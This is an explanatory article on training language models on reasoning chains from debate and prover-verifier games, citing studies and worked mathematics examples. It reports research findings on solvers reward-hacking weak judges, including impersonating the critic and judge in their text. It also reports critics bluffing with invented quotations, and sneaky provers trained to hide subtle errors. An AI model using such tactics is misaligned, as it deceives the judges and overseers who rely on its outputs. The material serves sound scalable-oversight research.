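# Fine-tuning a base language model on reasoning chains from adversarial training

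## What the approach is

Fine-tuning a language model on reasoning chains from adversarial training means teaching it to solve problems by imitating the written reasoning of another model, one whose solutions had to stand up to an opponent. The hope is that reasoning which survived an attack, or which its writer repaired after one, makes better teaching material than reasoning nobody challenged. The procedure has five steps:

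1. Produce: a model writes solutions to a set of problems while an opponent attacks them.
2. Select: a filter keeps some of the written reasoning and drops the rest, usually by checking final answers.
3. Convert: a program or another model turns what is left into training records, each with a problem, some reasoning and an answer.
4. Fine-tune: a second model trains on the records.
5. Test: the second model answers new problems alone.

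A base model is a language model that has learned to continue text from a very large corpus but has not yet been tuned to follow instructions. A reasoning chain, or chain, is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer, usually called a "chain of thought". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given text token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. If a program can score the attempts by checking their answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of other models.

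*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used most of these on one family of models. The researchers applied RL to a base model, rewarding correct final answers and correct format, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Later, the researchers sampled several responses per problem from another RL-trained checkpoint, kept only the correct ones, and discarded chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples for SFT. The pipeline is a large-scale precedent for selecting a trained model's chains and fine-tuning on them, although it involved no opponent.

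The solver proposes a solution, and its opponent, the critic, argues against it. A judge, which can be a model or a person, reads the exchange and decides who wins. Some set-ups replace the critic with a verifier, a model trained to score whether a solution is correct. The names of these roles vary between papers, and the solver is also called Alice, the proposer, the generator, the prover or the reasoner.

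### Debate as training, debate as prompting

The idea of training models by having them argue goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). A person can reward good answers only while they can still tell which answers are good. To address this problem, the paper proposes a game in which two agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, and each agent trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

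"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to be able to settle the point where the argument stops, without surveying all possible holidays.

The approach depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation could answer any question in the class PSPACE with the help of two optimal players, but only questions in NP by checking single answers. Most theorists believe NP is smaller than PSPACE.

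They also ran one experiment, in which two players, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels, its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the players chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The players weren't trained in this experiment either. They chose their moves by tree search, with the honest and lying roles fixed in advance, so the result is evidence about whether honesty wins under strong play, but not about whether training would lead to that outcome.

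The 2018 proposal uses debate as a source of training signal. Irving and colleagues note that at test time an agent can stop as soon as it has stated its answer. *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, a forum post from early 2020, proposed combining the win-or-lose reward with a supervised loss in one training run. The supervised loss trains the model to imitate the answers of a person working with the model's help.

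*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses "debate" for a different procedure, in which several copies of one model answer a question independently, then read each other's responses and update their own over a few rounds. The procedure has no judge or winner and doesn't change the model's weights. With three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo and two rounds, accuracy on a hundred grade-school word problems was 85.0%, compared with 77.0% for a single answer and 81.0% for a majority vote among independent answers. The lead over voting is about the same size as the error on each figure, roughly four points. The lead was larger on arithmetic expressions with six numbers, where debate reached 81.8% and voting 69.0%. The copies usually converged on one answer, but it was sometimes wrong, and they then affirmed it confidently.

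When discussing how much computation debate requires, Du and colleagues suggest in one sentence that it could generate data to distil back into "the original base model". They mean the model they started with, which was already a chat model and so not a base model in the sense used here. Apart from that, their suggestion outlines the five-step procedure, but with debaters that have not been trained to debate.

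### One problem through the five steps

One of the debates that Du and colleagues print is about how many gems are in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, so the correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595.

The first copy let x be the number of rubies but wrote the number of emeralds as 2(x − 35), subtracting the 35 in the wrong place. It then arrived at x = 40 by trial and error and answered 225. The second copy answered 595. In the next round, the first copy read that solution and used its count of 140 rubies. It correctly described the faulty assumption about emeralds but still applied it, getting 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 emeralds and a total of 560 gems. One round later, it answered 595.

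Du and colleagues did not train any model on this exchange, so the rest of the example is hypothetical. Suppose a separate critic had read the solution that ends in 560. It might object that the 35 is the difference between the numbers of diamonds and rubies, so it should not affect the number of emeralds, which is twice 140. The solver would then write 280 emeralds and a total of 595.

Selection is easy for this problem because the correct answer is known to be 595. A filter keeps the chains that end in 595 and drops those that end in 225 or 560. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which distils prompted debates into a single model, also prioritises "corrective trajectories", in which an agent takes a wrong step and reaches the right answer after criticism. The first copy's route from 225 to 595 would qualify, but the second copy's chain would not, because it was right from the start.

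Someone has to convert the exchange into text that makes sense from a single writer. In its last message, for example, the first copy says only that it has reviewed the other solutions and agrees with 595. The message includes no arithmetic, so a student trained on it would learn to endorse solutions it cannot see. One option is to remove the argument and keep a clean derivation: 175 − 35 = 140 rubies, 2 × 140 = 280 emeralds, 595 gems in all. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) do this in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, storing the question, the answer the debaters agreed on, and a compressed rationale. Another option is to keep the correction, so that the chain contains the wrong figure of 245 emeralds, then a note that the 35 does not belong there, then the correct figure of 280. This might teach the student to catch its own mistakes, but it might also teach it to make mistakes before correcting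 them.

Fine-tuning then adjusts the student's weights to make the records more probable. For a problem x, a chain r made of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, and an answer y, SFT minimises

L = −[ Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) + log p(y | x, r) ]

where p is the probability that the student assigns. The sum scores the student on every token of the chain, given the problem and the chain so far, and the last term scores it on the answer, given the problem and the whole chain. Luo and colleagues use an objective of this form in the simplest of their methods. Ordinary model-building now includes the same step without any debate: *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two SFT variants from one base checkpoint, one that learns to write its reasoning before the answer and one whose training data omits the reasoning altogether. Not every debate pipeline uses SFT here. Srivastava and colleagues update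 their student by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding it for matching the debaters' agreed answer, and "base" in their paper means whatever model they started from.

The test gives the student new problems, such as finding the total number of fruits in a basket with 60 apples, 12 fewer pears than apples, and three times as many plums as pears. The student writes one chain and one answer (the correct one here is 252), and nobody criticises either. The test measures how often the student's answers are right. It is useful to compare this accuracy with that of the same model before fine-tuning and that of a student trained on chains written without an opponent.

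### What counts as adversarial training

Adversarial training here means updating a model's weights through a game against an opponent, which did not happen in the treasure-chest debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, provides a clear example. A solver proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic attacks it, and a weaker judge model votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is right. If six of the votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Those rewards are used to update the weights of the one model that plays both roles, while the judge stays fixed. The model had been through SFT before the game began, so it was not a base model either. Including the critic made the solver less likely to win by fooling the judge.

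In a prompted debate, instructions alone produce the criticism, and the exchange doesn't change the models. Much of the machine-learning literature uses "adversarial training" to mean training on inputs, such as images or prompts, that someone has altered to cause errors, whereas the opponent in a debate criticizes the model's output.

What an experiment can show depends on whether the solver that wrote the chains was adversarially trained or only prompted. If a student improves after SFT on chains from prompted debates, the gain might come from the criticism, the extra attempts at each problem, the filter, or a teacher stronger than the student. It cannot come from anything the solver learned by playing against a critic, because the solver was not trained that way. Adversarial training may lead a solver to write out steps that critics used to attack, but it may equally lead it to use phrasings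 the judge favors. Most published tests of students use chains from prompted debates, and none seems to isolate the effect of chains from an adversarially trained solver.

Results on judging have the same limit. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran debates without training and found that a critic improved a weak judge's verdicts in three of five pairings and gave no benefit in the other two. They did not study the value of debate during training. Kenton and colleagues, who did train, report that the main benefit emerged during training. Results from prompted debates are therefore weak evidence of what trained players would produce, whether or not they show a benefit.

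Trained solvers also make it less clear which text counts as the chain. In the DeepMind set-up, the solver first writes hidden reasoning and then a visible solution. The critic attacked only the solution, since neither it nor the judge sees the hidden reasoning. The hidden reasoning is still the natural text for a student to imitate, because it comes closest to how the solver reached its answer.

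### Why fine-tune a second model

If playing against a critic improves a solver, one could use that solver directly. The argument for training a student model instead depends on hypotheses that experiments could refute.

The usual argument for training a student on debates is that it takes less computation to answer. Three debaters over two rounds write six responses where a student writes one, and Luo and colleagues note that in densely connected groups computation can grow with the square of the number of agents. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026), which uses debates to teach a weak model when to rely on retrieved documents, likewise runs the debate only while building the training data. The student saves computation compared with running a debate, but not compared with a trained solver, which already answers in one call. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking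 in RLAIF*, the blog post that shares its title with the DeepMind paper, that at deployment they keep only the solver's first response and discard the rest of the debate. The student therefore has to be smaller or better than the solver to be worth training.

Training the student might also take less compute. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) points out that RL-style methods are far less efficient than SFT because they typically need many attempts per problem before a correct one gives the model something to learn from. This comparison favours the student only if the chains already exist. A fair test would count the compute for the whole pipeline, including the debates and any training of the solver.

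A better argument for the approach is that it gives people control over what the student learns. It is hard to identify what the game changed in a solver's weights and delete the bad parts. Chains are text, so people can search them, count things in them and remove what they dislike, as DeepSeek-AI did with mixed languages. The hypothesis is that the student does not learn what the filter removes, which can be tested by training one student on filtered chains and another on unfiltered ones. The hypothesis would fail if chains that look fine still taught the student a bad habit.

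The student also starts as a base model that has not been through adversarial training. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the critic began nitpicking ambiguities in the wording of problems and, when allowed more words, using bold text and emphatic language. The solver relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. One set of weights played both roles, so the model that solves problems at deployment also learned to nitpick. The student might still pick up some of these habits from training on many thousands of the solver's chains. Conversion can leave out the critic's turns, along with their emphatic language, but the shortcuts are in the solver's own text, which the student is trained to copy.

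## Training a solver against a critic, with a judge deciding

Whether a trained solver's text is worth copying depends on the game used to train it. In the DeepMind game that Kenton and colleagues used, the solver writes a solution, then the critic writes a short critique. A longer version adds a rebuttal by the solver. The critic reasons in private before it writes. In both versions, the judge votes on the solver's original answer.

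| Text | Who reads it, apart from its writer |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning of either player | Nobody |
| Visible solution | The critic and the judge |
| Critique | The judge, and the solver if a rebuttal follows |
| Rebuttal | The judge |

The solver's reward is r, its share of the judge's votes, and the critic's is 1 − r, which makes this a constant-sum game. A rebuttal earns the same r as the solution it defends. A player that formats its private reasoning wrongly gets a reward of −1 instead, and a critique or rebuttal that exceeds the word limit loses an amount proportional to the excess. These rewards and penalties don't depend on the correct answers to the problems. The researchers used those answers only to measure the effects of training, because they intend the method for tasks where no such answers exist.

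One model has to learn both roles. For each problem, the training program picks a turn at random, generates the earlier turns once, then samples several versions of the chosen turn and plays each through to a verdict. It updates the model only on those versions. In the two-turn game, about half of the updates train the model to write solutions and half train it to attack them.

The critic gets almost no reward for admitting that a solution is correct. Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another that told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did with either prompt. The reward also influenced the solver more than the prompt did. When the researchers told the solver to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction,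 and its accuracy rose to about the usual peak.

### What the critic changed

The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, and the researchers kept half of them for validation. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was weaker than the solver it was grading.

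At its peak, the solver that trained against a critic got 74.74% of the validation problems right. The solver that trained on the judge's votes alone, with no critic, peaked at 72.63%. RLVR reached 77.30% and serves as an approximate ceiling. The critic therefore closed a little under half of the gap between judge reward and RLVR:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This 45% is a ratio of two small differences, so it is quite uncertain. The RLVR figure comes from one run, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 75.85%. If that were the true figure, the same 2.11 points would be about 66% of the gap. If the debate figure were instead 73.69%, the lower end of its own interval, the share would be about 23%. The comparison also pools three runs without a critic and four with one, and those four differed in word limit or prompt. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that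 debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

The critic made a larger difference after the peak. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising. For tasks without answer keys, this matters more than two points of peak accuracy because nobody can see when the peak has passed. Anyone collecting reasoning chains from a solver trained without a critic would not know which checkpoint to use.

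To follow what was happening to the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong solutions. Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.63 and the solver's average reward is 0.75. If the solver then learns to persuade the judge to accept 68 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, the average reward rises to 0.93 but the MCC drops to 0.25. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as this kind of fall in MCC during training. The MCC fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

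One of their transcripts shows the kind of wrong solution a hacked judge accepts. In the problem, a boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, and a secretary always types the letter on top of the pile. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. A solver trained without a critic assumed that letter 9 is always the first one typed after lunch, so that the order depends only on which of letters 1 to 7 remain, and answered 2⁷ = 128. However, letter 9 might have been typed before lunch, or it might arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and adding these up over all 128 sets of remaining letters gives 704.

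After its derivation, the solver wrote approving remarks in the voices of the critic and the judge, including "Bob can't find flaws". No critic took part in this run. The judge retraced the argument and accepted the answer, 128. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonations, and by 60% almost all did. Over the same training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

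Judge hacking isn't always easy to spot. The solvers in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained on grade-school word problems against judges that had no special preparation for grading. They exploited those judges easily, but the solutions that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions, so searching the chains for impersonation or flattery would not have found them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which of a judge's known weaknesses a solver will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before they start RL.

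In one transcript from a run with a critic, the game worked as intended. The problem was to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. The solver reduced it to a cubic equation that must have three positive roots, but then only checked that the cubic's derivative has real roots. This is necessary but not sufficient, and the solver got a minimum of about 15.86. The critic, limited to 100 words, correctly objected that the cubic has only one real root at the solver's chosen value, so this minimum can't be reached. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, and the judge ruled against the solver.

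Kenton and colleagues also tried to protect the judge without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. Asking the solver for short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and eventually made the hacking worse. This second result is a little discouraging for anyone collecting chains, since numbered steps would be easy to check and edit.

### When the critic hacks the judge

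In preliminary runs without a limit on critiques, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. When the critic wins regardless of the solution, the solver gets no more reward for a good solution than for a bad one, so it can't learn which solutions are better. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy collapsed in those runs. They point out that the critic has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its attack to a solution it has already read, while the solver has to prepare for any attack.

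Word limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the game balanced and led to similar peak accuracies. The limits apply only to the visible critique, so the critic's private reasoning can be any length. But some real errors take more than 150 words to explain to a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training with current models to end in judge hacking unless the rules restrain the players.

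Even with a limit, the critic's behaviour depended on the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its responses under fifty words, the critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The weakened judge was more accurate in the three-turn game, which added a rebuttal, than in the two-turn game, and more accurate in either game than with no critic. With the standard judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

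The critic could have learned enough to do better than bluff. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and used the correct answers to train only the critic. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* names two conditions under which an untrained critic is useful: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. The DeepMind result suggests that training can meet the first condition, while the second remains a problem.

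Kenton and colleagues compare their own experiment with a concurrent one on competition mathematics. They report that the solver in that experiment became more accurate even though the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. The critic attacked nearly everything in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with the solver at first and attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

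To see how both can happen at once, take the earlier example of 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions, and suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge accepting only 20 of the correct ones and 2 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.24, about as low as when the solver was hacking the judge, but the judge still accepts 29% of correct solutions and 7% of wrong ones. RL commonly compares each attempt's reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem, so even when rewards are low overall, the update favours correct attempts as long as they tend to get higher rewards than wrong ones.

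The two kinds of hacking therefore affect the solver differently. A critic that objects forcefully to every solution lowers all their rewards, and most of this reduction cancels out when the solutions are compared. A trick in the solver's own text raises the reward only for the attempts that contain it, so training makes the trick more common. The critic's hacking becomes a problem for the solver when the judge stops distinguishing between solutions, as probably happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

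The concurrent result also has weaknesses. It comes from a single random seed. The solver, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the solver learning to keep its reasoning within that limit.

### Whether the critic needs training

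Training the critic took up half of each batch in the DeepMind runs, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable. An untrained critic could avoid most of this overhead if it worked equally well.

In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this with best-of-N selection, which draws several samples from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether each solution was correct, and its probability of answering "yes" was the score. The researchers could strengthen the critic by selecting the critiques that lowered a solution's score the most, and could separately strengthen the solver by selecting the solutions that still scored well after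 criticism.

If N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), drawing n of them with replacement and keeping the best one selects the solution of rank k with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of selection, and the bottom 25 have a combined chance of about 0.1%. This is strong selection pressure, and it is applied without changing the model's weights.

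The 28 problems in the main experiment were programming tasks, proofs in the formal language Lean, and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Selecting solutions on the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles, but on the programming tasks it lowered accuracy while the solver won more often. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on both programming and Lean. Making the critic stronger had no measurable effect on accuracy in any of the three areas. A rebuttal helped with programming and puzzles but hurt in Lean, and making the rebuttal stronger made no difference either. On programming and puzzles, adding the critic helped more than giving the solver an equivalent amount of extra thinking.

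A follow-up to the study tested two uses of extra critiques separately. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming tasks with a rebuttal. Much of the apparent effect of adversarial pressure may therefore come from a less noisy score.

This matters for producing reasoning chains because best-of-N selection can also be used to choose them. A developer could sample fifty solutions to a problem, have a prompted critic attack each one several times, and fine-tune the student on those that best withstand the attacks on average. This would not require training a solver or a critic. On Arcadia's evidence, training the critic for this purpose would waste compute.

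The DeepMind results suggest the opposite. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that a solver trained against a fixed critic did no better than one trained with no critic. They conclude that the critic probably has to train alongside the solver, but they give no figures for these runs. The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-N selection can only choose among the outputs of an unchanged model, whereas a solver trained over thousands of RL updates can discover a trick that works on every problem and against every critique a fixed critic is likely to produce. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that such tricks generalize easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, what the solver learned about persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than what it learned about mathematics.

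Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation of its method, along with the small number of problems and the judge's one-word answers, though letting the judge reason first changed little on the programming tasks. The researchers don't consider it settled whether strengthening the critic helps, because their estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger, which could hide a small benefit. They had also turned off the critic's private reasoning to save money, and the critic often raised several false objections before a real one, giving the judge reason to distrust it. A critic that could think before writing might gain more from being strengthened.

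An older experiment also casts doubt on the role of criticism. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about short stories. The judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Training the debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training had no such effect in consultancy, where one model argues to the judge with no opponent. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much from the stories, which probably helped the judge.

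But replying to an opponent seems to have contributed little. Across the training checkpoints, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time when it read two consultants side by side who hadn't seen each other's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that explicit refutation didn't yet play a role in the judge's decisions. Their result is about the judge, not the quality of the solutions, since the debaters couldn't choose which answer to defend.

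Training can also fail. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) replaced the critic with an estimator. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, the estimator gives a probability that each is true, and the prover picks the one whose probability it predicts is most wrong. This repeats until the claim is simple enough for a stronger model to check. In theory, this makes it hard for a dishonest prover to hide a flaw in a part of the argument that nobody can check.

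The training did not work with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main run, and the prover's rewards stayed negative or close to zero. The smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou argue that the theory's incentives don't translate into something gradient-based training can learn, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But they also list small models, shallow debates and a noisy checker as limitations, and say the result does not refute the theory. The experiment can't really separate these explanations, because the prover hardly learned anything. Its divergence from the starting model, which measures how much its output changed, stayed almost flat.

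That measurement would be a useful check before collecting any chains. If training has barely changed a solver, its chains are in effect chains from a prompted debate, even if the training took four days, as it did for Guan and Hou's largest model.

### Which text to harvest

After a game ends, a developer has to decide which parts of the text the student will learn to write. The whole transcript is the least suitable choice, because much of it was written to win an argument. Kenton and colleagues state that a lying critic is not necessarily a failure, since they only care about the solver's first response. In debates with assigned sides, such as those of Arnesen and colleagues, one debater in every pair argues for a wrong answer. The prompts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise forbid debaters to abandon the statement they have to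 defend.

A critique can lead to the right verdict and still contain bad mathematics. In one of Arcadia Alignment's programming problems, a solver guessed a formula for the average length of a random walk on a tree. The winning critique tested it on a tree with a centre and two leaves, where the formula gives 6 steps. The critic said the correct figure was 4, and the judge's confidence in the solution fell to zero. The formula is wrong, but the correct figure is 5: one step to the first leaf, one step back, and on average three more to reach the other leaf. A student trained on this exchange would learn to reach a correct conclusion through an incorrect calculation.

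The rebuttals in DeepMind's three-turn game don't contain repaired solutions, which some developers would like to have as training material. The judge rules on the solver's original answer, so the solver gains nothing by admitting a mistake, and the prompt tells it to argue against the critique as hard as it can. With the weakened judge, the solver came to fill its rebuttals with capital letters and accusations against the critic. To get repaired solutions from adversarial training, developers would have to change the game so that the judge rules on a revised answer.

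The visible solution is the only text in the form of a solution that both the critic and the judge examined. It is also likely to be easy to follow, though perhaps not only because of training. The solver's prompt already states that an opponent will look for errors and that the solver's reasoning must be "exceptionally legible, robust, and easy for the judge to follow". An untrained solver with the same prompt would be a sensible comparison.

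Winning the game is weak evidence that the steps of a visible solution are sound, because Kenton and colleagues instructed the judge to rule on the final answer and not on the reasoning. A solution with a faulty step and a correct answer should therefore win, and the critic gains nothing by mentioning the faulty step unless doing so would mislead the judge. The one exception is that the judge is instructed to reject solutions that rely on advanced results without proving them. Ruling on the final answer also makes the judge's job harder, since after finding a flaw in the reasoning, it may still have to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is right. A developer who uses the judge as a filter therefore gets an estimate of whether the answer is correct, which a program can check better for problems with known answers.

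The critic affects the hidden reasoning only through the reward for the solution that follows. This may be an advantage, because the solver has less incentive to aim that reasoning at the judge. But the reasoning could also contain anything that happened to precede a winning solution, including plans for how to win, and it doesn't have to agree with the visible solution. In the runs where Kenton and colleagues told the solver to deceive, they suggested in the prompt that it solve the problem correctly in private and then plant a subtle error in the visible version. A developer who joins hidden reasoning to a visible answer should at least check that the reasoning leads to that answer.

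## Training a solver against a verifier

In prover-verifier games, the solver writes only one text, so it can't have hidden reasoning that disagrees with its visible solution. These games replace the critic and the judge with a verifier much smaller than the solver, and reward the solver for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. The aim is to make solutions legible, meaning that a weaker model or a person can easily check them.

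The idea comes from interactive proofs in complexity theory, in which a powerful prover (here, the solver) must convince a weak verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers have mainly used prover-verifier games to train models, not to check individual answers. In the main experiment with language models, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4-family models on grade-school word problems (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024).

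Checkability here means two properties, which real models only approximate. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to deceive it.

### How the rounds work

The game repeats four steps:

1. The prover writes solutions to many problems, and a program checks the final answers.
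2. The verifier trains on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.
3. The prover trains by RL while the verifier stays fixed. A prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover should write wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. Solutions from both roles join the verifier's training data, and both models return to their original weights for the next round.

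Unlike the DeepMind debate game, this one needs an answer key. To train the verifier, Kirchner and colleagues used pairs of solutions to one problem x, a correct one z₁ and a wrong one z₂, and maximised

log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

and V is the verifier's score. If the correct solution scores 2 points higher, the verifier is in effect 88% confident that it is the correct one of the pair.

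The prover's reward starts from the same score, minus the average for all its solutions to that problem in that role. A solution at or below the average gets −1. Above the average, a solution earns the difference if it fits the assigned role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Suppose the prover wrote the same four solutions in each role, with an average score of 0.5:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
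|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, Kirchner and colleagues deliberately gave the unconvincing correct solution a lower reward than the fairly convincing wrong one. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles, and the researchers suspect the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. With the reward in the table, a small classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round.

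*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the experiment, shows how the sneaky prover changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was right, but it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The second mistake is harder to see because a reader has to compare the calculation with the problem.

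The size of the verifier also matters. Most experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth of the compute, training became unstable, and one solution to the same problem contained rambling text about "useful notations" before giving the answer as 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

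### The legibility tax

The game made solutions easier to check, but it improved accuracy less than training only for correct answers did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for a solver trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the game achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training, which would mean the model started at around 40%.

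The correctness-only solver began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. The participants made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised correctness-only solutions as on less optimised ones. They judged the helpful prover's solutions from the end of the game about as well as those of the starting model. The verifier had never trained on human judgements, so this is good evidence that legibility to a small model can carry over to people, at least for grade-school mathematics.

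A developer collecting the helpful prover's chains would have to choose a checkpoint carefully. Later rounds produced better chains, but within each round the helpful prover's accuracy rose and then fell towards the end, possibly because it shares its weights with the sneaky prover. The shared weights also mean that the model has had as much practice at writing convincing wrong solutions as correct ones, so the developer should still check its final answers.

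### A separate translator

The tax may come from using one text both to find the answer and to show that it is right. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model for accuracy and another to turn its reasoning into a legible justification. Kim and Lee built a version of this in 2026. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A translator rewrites each of the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. The opponent is a sneaky translator, which also receives the correct answer and writes a convincing solution that ends in a wrong answer.

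The solver and translators were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B. On 1,024 grade-school test problems, training raised the solver's accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%. The translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. When Kim and Lee trained the same model in the ordinary game, without a separate solver, its accuracy reached only 22.3%.

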